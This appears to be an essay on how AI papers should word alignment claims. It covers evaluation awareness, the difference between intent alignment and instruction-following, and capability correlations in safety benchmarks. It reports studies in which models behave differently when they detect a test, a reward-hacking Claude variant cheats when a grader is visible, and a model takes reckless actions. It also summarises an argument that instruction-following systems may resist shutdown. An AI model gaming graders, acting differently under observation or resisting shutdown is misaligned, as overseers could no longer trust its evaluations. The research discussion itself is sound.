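Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Researchers often also use the term for the mere ability to recognise a test, which is easier to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asking each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Some questions were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

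Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because the questions draw attention to the issue. Their real-use transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. The identity of the model that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

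Another measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is a lower bound on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. Newer models appear to be more aware still. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. An earlier review by thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes Google's model as much more aware too, with an unclear effect on its results.

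Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

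The difference seems to have come from what the models inferred about the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded in 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, these six models complied more often in real use than in the test, whereas Santos-Grueiro describes benchmarks as giving upper bounds on observable compliance. An author should not present a test score as either the best or the worst behaviour that users will see.

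Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, so that cheating was rewarded. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A paper based only on the ungraded tests could truthfully report that this model met its standard, which is a good reason to require authors to state the test conditions.

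Researchers can also target awareness directly by suppressing the patterns inside a model that encode the presence of a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.8, cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception increased moderately. Suppressing a meaningless pattern as a control reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the real ones, so the cause remains uncertain.

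Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how detectable a test is along with its results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial audits that search for failures. In Santos-Grueiro's terms, these methods enlarge $\mathcal{H}_E$, and observing real use also removes some of the cues that mark a test.

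### How one system card words its conclusions

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 comes close to the proposed wording in places. Its summary of the alignment assessment begins "In tests of its behavior" and rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. The next claim, that Mythos 5 shows "more aligned behavior" than other developers' models, still applies "aligned" to behaviour.

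The summary also acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and adds that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This last claim is about an inner state, and the evidence for it comes from examining the model's internal workings, which behavioural tests don't do. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't apply to such evidence, because it covers only what an evaluator can learn from inputs and outputs. Such evidence may prove to be the best way to distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same test results. However, Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

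The card also rates alignment risk. In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Either rating is a forecast about deployment that depends on more than the model's behaviour in tests. In the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from deployment remain low "given our current mitigations", so that judgement depends partly on the safeguards around the model.

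A developer deciding whether to release a model can't avoid forecasts of this kind. The proposal only asks authors to show where their report of behaviour ends and what further evidence supports the rest. With looser wording, a reader can't tell whether a claim concerns test results or a disposition. For example, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "a broadly well-aligned model" in that model's card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". According to Campsie and colleagues, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model".

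### Objections to the argument and the label

A sceptic could object that Santos-Grueiro has only restated the problem of induction. No finite set of observations settles what happens in unobserved cases, and scientists generalise anyway. The objection is right about the theorem's logic, since the third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro partly concedes this by relating the result to older work on how evidence underdetermines theories and to the limits of software testing.

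But generalising is reasonable only when the observed cases resemble the rest. A pollster who samples voters at random can infer a good deal about voters outside the sample. Benchmark prompts are not a random sample of what users type, and Li and colleagues' results show that models can often tell the two apart. Adding a thousand prompts in the same style would make the score more precise but would not fix this problem. So the argument, unlike general doubts about induction, supports a practical demand to test models under conditions they cannot distinguish from use.

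A more specific version of the objection is that training may favour simple solutions, and "it refuses harmful requests" is simpler than "it refuses them when they look like a benchmark". Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning produced the Llama model's split behaviour. That shows a model can learn the split, but the fine-tuning aimed at it, so the result is weak evidence of how often the split arises by accident. The Anthropic experiment is better evidence because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the model's different treatment of ethical questions under grading was a side effect of training on tasks that rewarded cheating. However, the researchers had picked the worst tasks available, and it is still unknown how common such splits are after normal preference training.

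Testing is still useful under this argument, and Santos-Grueiro calls behavioural evaluation indispensable for assessing capability and filtering out incompetent systems. The argument also doesn't imply that a model that passes is deceiving anyone.

The objections to the label are harder to answer. "Behaviourally aligned" keeps the disputed word "aligned", and the adverb is easily dropped in a paper's title or a news story. The label is also ambiguous, because a reader could take it to mean that the model behaves as people do. That is a different property, and Yuan and colleagues found that preference training can reduce it. Stating the standard in full fixes the ambiguity, but the label then adds little beyond a convenient heading for the results, and it is a poor substitute for them.

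For the sample abstract, suppose that the authors set a pass mark of 85% in advance, and that their test was the one described above, with an AI judge as the scorer. The concluding sentence would become:

> The final version of the model refused 450 of 500 harmful one-line requests in English, with no system prompt, as scored by an AI judge. This met the standard we set before testing, which was to refuse at least 85%. We call the model behaviourally aligned in this sense only. We did not test longer conversations or measure whether the model can tell our test from ordinary use.

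Authors who distrust the label can delete the third sentence and keep the rest.

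## Separating intent alignment from instruction-following

Neither "preference-tuned" nor "behaviourally aligned" describes what a model is trying to do. Some authors use scores on instruction-following tests to describe this. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark with the claim that instruction following determines "how well a model's outputs align with user intent". A third proposal for narrower claims is to separate the two ideas, because a model can score highly on instruction-following without having intent alignment. "Instruction-following" would mean doing what the text of a request says, as scored by a test, and "intent alignment" would mean trying to do what the operator wants.

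### What Christiano's definition leaves out

In April 2018, Paul Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers A's motives but not its competence or its knowledge of what H wants. Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or misjudge H's tastes and still be aligned, so better information would make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned.

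Suppose A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. In one sense, A is trying to do something H doesn't want. Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A is buying the apples out of a desire to do whatever H wants. An aligned system would also use its best judgement about when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it could get that wrong too.

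One early reader defended the definition because it lets researchers ask separately how to build a system that is trying to help and how to make it competent enough to succeed. A system that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but the reader thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Another reader objected that this division moves urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, into the "competence" part, where they look less important. Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't settle research priorities, and said he mostly wanted to be able to discuss the problem separately. Regardless of priorities, the narrow sense is useful for reading papers because it identifies a property that most experiments don't measure.

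Christiano also calls the definition "extremely imprecise", since nobody knows quite how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He argues that we can't assume a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he points out, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. By the same reasoning, training a model on helpfulness comparisons doesn't establish that it is trying to be helpful.

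### What an instruction-following score measures

Each ComplexIF task is a conversation $x$ containing between one and 20 constraints, which may appear at different points. The model writes the final reply, $r$. For each of the $k$ constraints, a verifier $v_j$ returns 1 if the reply meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues multiply the results:

$$\text{pass}(x,r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x,r)$$

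A model that misses one requirement fails the whole task. In 1,245 of the tasks, the constraints are formatting rules, such as using a keyword a given number of times, and a program checks them. Another 1,471 tasks have broader criteria, such as staying in character as a tour guide, and AI judges assess most of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models on the program-checked tasks, passing 48.4%. The average was 25.1%.

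Much of the variation in these scores seems to reflect differences in competence. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed it in all 369 attempts, but this is weak evidence that they weren't trying. Switching on reasoning, so that the model works through the problem before answering, raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, and it is unlikely to have done so by improving the model's intentions.

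Another task required a poem in which each sentence after the first began with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the checker rejected the poem. This failure is nearly as good evidence of what the model was trying to do as a pass would have been.

### Four combinations of words and intent

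A reply can follow an instruction or depart from it, and in either case it can serve the person's purpose or fail to.

In the simplest case, a reply both follows the instructions and serves the user's intent. In the poem task, Gemini 3.1 Pro met both format rules. The user had also asked for the poem to feel timeless and elegant. The program didn't check for elegance, but if the poem did feel that way, the reply served the intent as well.

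A reply can also satisfy the wording of a prompt but not its intent. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give an example from a model they had trained too heavily on constraints. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The reply just repeats the keywords in bold, without answering the question. A program that checks only length, keywords and highlighting could still accept this reply.

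The same researchers measured the effect more generally by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with the constraint checkers as its reward. This model got better at following constraints but worse at the tasks they were attached to. Its score on IFBench, their benchmark of 58 new constraint types, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 judged how well replies answered the prompts with the constraints removed, it preferred the model from before this training. Rewarding general answer quality as well raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30.

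A model can sometimes serve a user's intent better by departing from the literal instruction. For example, a tenant might ask for a summary of a lease in at most 100 words, and the model might write 112 because a shorter version would leave out the deadline for giving notice. If the tenant only wanted something quick to read, they would welcome the extra words.

But if the tenant has to paste the summary into a form that cuts it off at 100 words, the same reply fails at both. The conversation could be identical in the two situations, so even a perfect judge of the text could not tell them apart without knowing more about the tenant.

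| | Serves the intent | Fails the intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the checked constraints** | Pass | Pass |
| **Breaks a checked constraint** | Fail | Fail |

A program-checked score distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. Scoring content as well helps distinguish the columns in the top row. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, criticise IFBench and the older IFEval because their scores don't reflect performance on the main task. Their own benchmark asks for a document and scores whether each section covers what it has to, so a reply that satisfies every formatting rule without producing a meaningful document scores close to zero. An AI judge assesses the coverage, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators (1 would be perfect). This method should give the flower-shop reply a low score, but it wouldn't detect that a document meeting every listed requirement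 still isn't what somebody needed.

In these benchmarks, there is often no real person who wants what the prompt requests. Goldstein and colleagues generate their tasks from Wikipedia topics. Xu and colleagues start from existing requests, but they use a language model to simulate the user and a program to choose the format rules at random. The person who first asked about the flower shop presumably did not want the word "interview" to appear five times. The benchmarks still measure a useful skill, but the only "user intent" they can test against is the text of the prompt.

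Even if every reply were sorted correctly into the four categories, the results would describe only outcomes. A model could serve people's purposes without trying to, for example because it expects a grader to approve.

### The Codex test

Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on Codex offers a way to use outcomes as evidence about motives. Under its test, a model is misaligned if it gives a worse answer although it can give a better one and can tell which the user wants. The two capability conditions keep the test from counting incompetence as misalignment, as when a model writes bad code because it can't write good code.

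Here, a model counts as "capable" of a task if researchers can get it to do the task with a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or by altering its internals, provided that the method draws on an ability the model already has. A model also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires the same ability.

Chen and colleagues wrote solutions to 30 programming problems with subtle mistakes, such as off-by-one errors. The code often ran but returned the wrong answer. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three wrong ones, or none. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

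Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy examples or none, which showed that it was capable of better code than it produced in the other two cases. Chen and colleagues thought Codex was better described as trying to continue the prompt in the manner of its training data than as trying to help the user, and a model that continues prompts this way will complete confused code with more confused code.

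The evidence for the other capability condition is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to recognise the instruction to write correct code, and inferred that it could tell what the user wanted, but they didn't report doing the fine-tuning. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that they impaired the model's performance, which would be incompetence. They thought this unlikely because the public code that Codex learned from is full of similar bugs.

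Current models need different test cases because developers now train them to answer requests, not just to continue text. Prompts like the flower-shop question would be a reasonable start, because the constraints pull the model away from the task. Researchers would first have to ask the people making the requests which of two replies they preferred. They would then have to show that the model can produce the preferred reply, constraints included. (Tülu's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems fell only from 84.3 to 83.2 during the constraint training, so lost arithmetic ability would not be a good explanation for failure.) Finally, they would have to test whether the model can pick out the reply the person wanted, for example by showing it both replies in a separate conversation.

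ComplexIF provides only a small part of this. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it within eight tries, which shows that the task has a solution but not that the model under test can find it.

The test also has a flaw that matters more for capable models. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 would have got the poem right on a second attempt, and would have spotted the mismatch between "sea" and "Sea-light" if asked. The Codex conditions, read literally, would count this one-word slip as intent misalignment, whereas Christiano's definition allows for honest mistakes. The best fix is to look for a pattern across many attempts. Codex's errors became more frequent when the surrounding code was bad, which is much harder to explain as carelessness.

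### Instructions, intentions and values

The alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that people talk past each other because they use "alignment" to refer to several goals. Value alignment means building a system whose values are close enough to humanity's that people would be happy for it to act independently. Personal intent alignment means building one that does what a particular person or small group wants in the short term. Herd thinks optimists about alignment usually mean personal intent alignment, while their critics respond by citing the difficulties of value alignment.

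Herd considers instruction-following the most likely way for developers to attempt personal intent alignment, which he describes as pretty much following instructions as they were intended. He means a goal that a future system would have, whereas a benchmark score measures a model's replies. He also says that directing a language model's behaviour isn't alignment in the important sense.

Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, expects developers to choose instruction-following as the goal for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Instruction-following keeps the developers in control and gives them some chance to correct mistakes. They could also tell the system to be honest about its own aims, or to check what they mean before acting. But Herd has become less confident that this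 approach would be easy, for four reasons.

- **Resisting new goals.** A system that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction or switching it off. Herd suggests making it care most about following future instructions. But a system that has been shut down can't follow those either, so he adds a standing order that puts shutdown first. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack".
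- **Identifying the principal.** The system has to know whose instructions count, what to do if that person dies, and how to recognise an impostor. Users can already get current models to ignore their restrictions with cleverly written prompts, and a stronger drive to follow instructions might make this worse.
- **Human misuse.** A system that faithfully follows instructions will follow foolish or malicious ones, and the danger grows as more people control such systems.
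- **Mixed training.** Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. If a system can remember its own conclusions about how to interpret these competing goals, its eventual aims become difficult to predict.

Herd still thinks instruction-following may be the best realistic option, mainly as a step towards value alignment. A commenter replied that refusal training produces only a reflex, and that a capable system will have to weigh harm to other people, so it will need to understand human values much sooner than Herd's plan suggests. Herd partly agreed, and said developers might end up mixing instruction-following with value alignment.

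Whose instructions count already matters in ordinary papers. In the sample abstract, the model refuses more harmful requests after training. The users who made those requests wanted answers, so the result counts against intent alignment with the user, but it may count in favour of intent alignment with the developer. If an intent claim doesn't name the operator, readers can therefore interpret the same refusal as a success or a failure.

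In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko proposes replacing the word "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" would mean making AI systems do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether those intentions are good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls split fairly evenly between these two readings of "alignment". He compares the present usage to having a single field, "Gud Car Studies", for both people who design engines and people who write navigation software. He argues that without a separate word for goals, researchers drift towards aimability, where it is easier to improve a metric and publish a paper.

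The new words have the advantage that nobody would take "aimable" to mean "good". But an aimable system will do what somebody intends, not just try to, so the term includes competence and excludes Christiano's well-meaning but clumsy assistant. The definition also lists developer and user together, as though they always wanted the same thing. "Aimability" is a reasonable replacement for "alignment" as the name of a research field, but "intent alignment" is more precise for a claim about a particular model.

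### Whether there is an intent to align with

A critic of Herd's approach has argued that intent alignment is incoherent. On this view, every instruction is ambiguous, so a system has to resolve the ambiguities as its developers would wish, or ask them and then resolve the ambiguities in their answers. It also has to balance conflicting instructions and serve the spirit of a request, which may mean refusing its developers when they ask for something that would be terrible by their own standards. The critic thinks a system that did all this would be acting on its developers' "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. The critic also thinks a system that fell short of this would sooner or later do something its developers didn't want.

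Herd agrees that long-term intent is close to incoherent, because people don't have many long-term intentions, and says he means short-term intent. The critic answers with a case in which a rogue programmer takes over the system's instruction channel. A system that obeys the programmer doesn't seem to be serving its developers, and one that recognizes the takeover must deeply understand what they want.

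Christiano's definition handles this case rather well. If the system is fooled, it has made a mistake and may still be aligned. If it notices the takeover and doesn't care, it isn't trying to do what its developers want. Most of the critic's requirements are things a system must get right to *succeed* in serving people, and Christiano deliberately leaves success out of his definition.

The phrase "what H wants" has no definite meaning in some situations, and Christiano says it is even more problematic than "trying". In other situations its meaning is clear. The person with the flower-shop question, for example, wanted a price. A human assistant can try to do what an employer wants without a theory of the employer's ideal values, and can usually tell when to ask. The vagueness is a much stronger objection to plans to let powerful systems act for long periods without supervision, because unusual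 cases accumulate and nobody is available to ask. Researchers studying current models can avoid most of the problem by testing requests on which the person has a definite preference.

### What the sample abstract would have to show

The sample abstract contains none of the evidence that an intent claim needs. The paper would first have to name the operator. It would then need requests whose literal wording differs from their purpose, along with a record of what the requesters wanted. The 68% result can't replace this evidence, because an AI judge chose those answers and nobody asked a requester. For the model's failures, the paper would need to report the Codex test, with repeated attempts to separate slips from a pattern.

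If the model had no failures of this kind, the authors could say only that they had found no intent misalignment on these requests, because the Codex conditions are sufficient for misalignment and not necessary. To claim more, they would need evidence of why the model gives the answers people want, and Chen and colleagues thought that this would take tools for looking inside the model. An honest report of a first attempt might read:

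> We take the operator to be the person making the request. We collected 200 requests whose wording conflicts with their purpose, and each requester chose between two answers in advance. On 31 requests, the model gave the kind of answer the requester had not chosen in most of ten attempts. On 19 of these, it could identify which kind the requester wanted and could produce it under a different prompt. We count those 19 as intent misalignment and do not claim that the model is intent-aligned.

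## Reporting how far a safety score tracks general capability

A paper can name its training method, limit its claims to tested behaviour, make no claims about intent, and still mislead readers about progress on safety. Suppose a developer replaces the 8-billion-parameter model in the sample abstract with a much larger one and changes nothing else. The larger model will probably do better on a test of truthfulness because it has learned more facts, and on a test of moral judgement because it interprets the questions more accurately. If the developer then calls the new model safer, readers may attribute the gain to safety research when it came from the model's size.

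A fourth proposal for narrower claims is to report how closely a safety score tracks general capability. It comes from *Safetywashing*, which Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They looked for differential safety progress, meaning improvement in a safety property beyond what general capability gains would bring.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already raised this worry in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They asked researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and provided a form for researchers to fill in about their own papers. One question on the form is how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on steering models through their internal representations, answers that the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so there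 is no broad gain in capability. This argument is sensible, but it requires no measurement. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments were too easy to construct on either side, and they proposed a measurement instead.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts with a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and common-sense puzzles (Winogrande). They made one table for 26 chat models, fine-tuned for instructions or conversation, and another for 27 base models without that training.

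They then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an easy test on which all the models score between 85% and 95% counts as much as a hard one on which they range from 5% to 60%.

The next step reduces each row to a single number. Let $B_{ij}$ be the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. The capability score of model $i$ is the weighted sum

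$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

The weights $w_j$ are those that spread the models out as much as possible, subject to their squares adding up to 1. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component. A plain average would use equal weights. In the comments on adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper, adamk explains that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but he suspects that an average would lead to much the same conclusions. (Standardising has already given every benchmark the same spread, so the ones that gain weight are in practice those that agree best with the others.)

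One number is a fair summary only if the benchmarks mostly agree. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. The first figure is about what the average agreement between benchmarks implies. Pairs of capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675 across the chat models, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the component would capture

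$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.675}{12} \approx 70\%$$

The other 30% or so consists of differences that the capability score leaves out, such as a model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level. The premise has held up since then. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component captured 79.4% of the variance in a recent set of results from frontier models.

Among the chat models, capability scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Zero is the average of those 26 models, so a score can only be interpreted relative to the set of models it came from.

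Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, turned the scores round where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capability scores. This is the capability correlation. It uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

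For an invented example, take six models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on capability, from lowest to highest, and 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 on a safety benchmark. Four of the models differ by one place and two don't differ, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.886$$

Identical orders would give 1, exactly opposite orders −1, and unrelated orders something near 0.

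Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so they would report this one as 88.6%. The square of the correlation, about 78% here, is a better guide to how much capability accounts for, because it gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line fit to the other explains. The 88.6% figure is not itself a share of the safety score.

As a check, they repeated the exercise with each model's training computation, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The results were usually similar. Among base models, the capability score had a rank correlation of 96.5% with training computation.

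### What the study found in 2024

The chat models gave these results on some of the better-known benchmarks:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations as people do | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
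| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. They also cite the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which is 67.5% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They treat correlations below 40% as low. By these standards, about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability.

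*Safetywashing* sets no exact threshold for a "high" correlation, and Chatbot Arena shows why one would be useful. The paper describes Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation with the capability component as high, although it is slightly below the average for capability benchmarks. Squaring it gives 39%, so the component leaves most of the variation in the Arena ranking unexplained. The published abstract says that the component "largely" explains the variation on many safety benchmarks, which is fair for ETHICS (68%) and MT-Bench (62%) but not for Chatbot Arena.

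MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for how papers use the word "aligned", because they are the study's measures of alignment with human preferences. Both reward answers that a person or an AI judge prefers, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. IFEval, an instruction-following test that uses a program to check constraints, came out at 57.8%, which fits the earlier evidence that such tests partly measure competence.

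Benchmarks' titles and descriptions were poor guides to how closely their scores track general capability. ANLI, a reading test made of questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, had a correlation of 81.5%. Jailbreak tests are also adversarial, but their correlations were between −28% and −43%. ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider right, which a capable model will have, while the sycophancy test measures how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest this difference between knowledge and propensity as a rough explanation, but say that nobody should rely on it without measuring the correlation.

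Two versions of the bias benchmark BBQ differ just as much. In the ambiguous version, a question might mention that Maria and John go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. This version had a capability correlation of −37.3%. In the other version, the passage supplies the answer, which makes it close to an ordinary reading test, and the correlation was 76.8%. The BBQ paper presented the second version as a contrast to the first, but Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

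All of these figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The most capable models in the main analysis were open ones such as Llama-3 70B Instruct. When adamk and colleagues added GPT-4o in an appendix, it was already clearly ahead of the rest. They also warn that the correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA seemed to track capability less closely among weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern. An author who cites the −66.8% for a model released this year is therefore citing a number that the researchers expected to go out of date.

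The general finding has held up better than the specific figures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias score reported for recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

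### Why two calibration scores disagree

Calibration is the clearest case in the study, because the algebra shows exactly where capability enters the score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score or root mean square (RMS) calibration error, and lower is better for both.

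Suppose a model answers with confidence $c$, and that a share $a$ of the answers it gives at this confidence are right. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Right answers contribute $(1-c)^2$ and wrong ones $c^2$, so the average is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The term $(a-c)^2$ is the calibration error. Averaging it over all levels of confidence and taking the square root gives the RMS calibration error. The other term, $a(1-a)$, is called refinement and doesn't involve the confidence. Once a model is right more than half the time, this term shrinks as accuracy rises.

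A hypothetical model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its RMS error is 0, but its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. A second hypothetical model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time. Its RMS error is 0.15, but its Brier score is $0.15^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.07$. The badly calibrated model has a much better (lower) Brier score because it answers correctly more often.

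Real models showed the same pattern. Ren and colleagues compared each calibration measure with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the capability score. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error, after they reversed both so that higher meant better. RMS error was less independent of accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Its correlation there was 47.9%, above the study's own cutoff for "low", while the Brier score's was 99.2%.

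According to the study, researchers can still use the Brier score quite safely to compare ways of calibrating one model if the model's answers stay the same, because the refinement term then hardly changes. It is a problem when they use the score to rank different models and call the best-scoring one better calibrated.

### What a high or low correlation leaves open

A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions wants true answers, whatever produces them, so a truthfulness score is informative even if a capability score would have predicted it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they argue that if a property improves whenever models get bigger, a developer who improves it hasn't necessarily made differential safety progress, and safety researchers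 could better spend their time on problems that bigger models won't fix.

The advice about priorities assumes that the benchmark captures the property people worry about, and adamk and colleagues concede in a footnote that it might not. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and a model that correctly rejects them could still deceive its user about something else. A high correlation on TruthfulQA is a reason to expect fewer misconceptions from future models, but it is very little evidence about deception.

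It is also hard to know what causes a high correlation. A commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work done on them. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability itself did nothing for safety. adamk agreed that a correlation doesn't establish an intrinsic or causal connection, and that it depends on the choice of models and on the benchmarks behind the capability score. (The choice of models can matter a lot. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw one correlation fall from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.) The paper's own wording is stronger, since it treats a high correlation as indicating that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

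The objection has the odd consequence that successful safety research can raise a benchmark's correlation with capability, which adamk accepts. He hopes researchers will find training methods that make every safety property improve along with capability. Suppose they found one for sycophancy and every developer adopted it, with the richest developers applying it most thoroughly to their best models. The sycophancy correlation would move from negative to positive because the method had worked, but a reader applying the study's rule would conclude that the benchmark had stopped measuring anything distinct.

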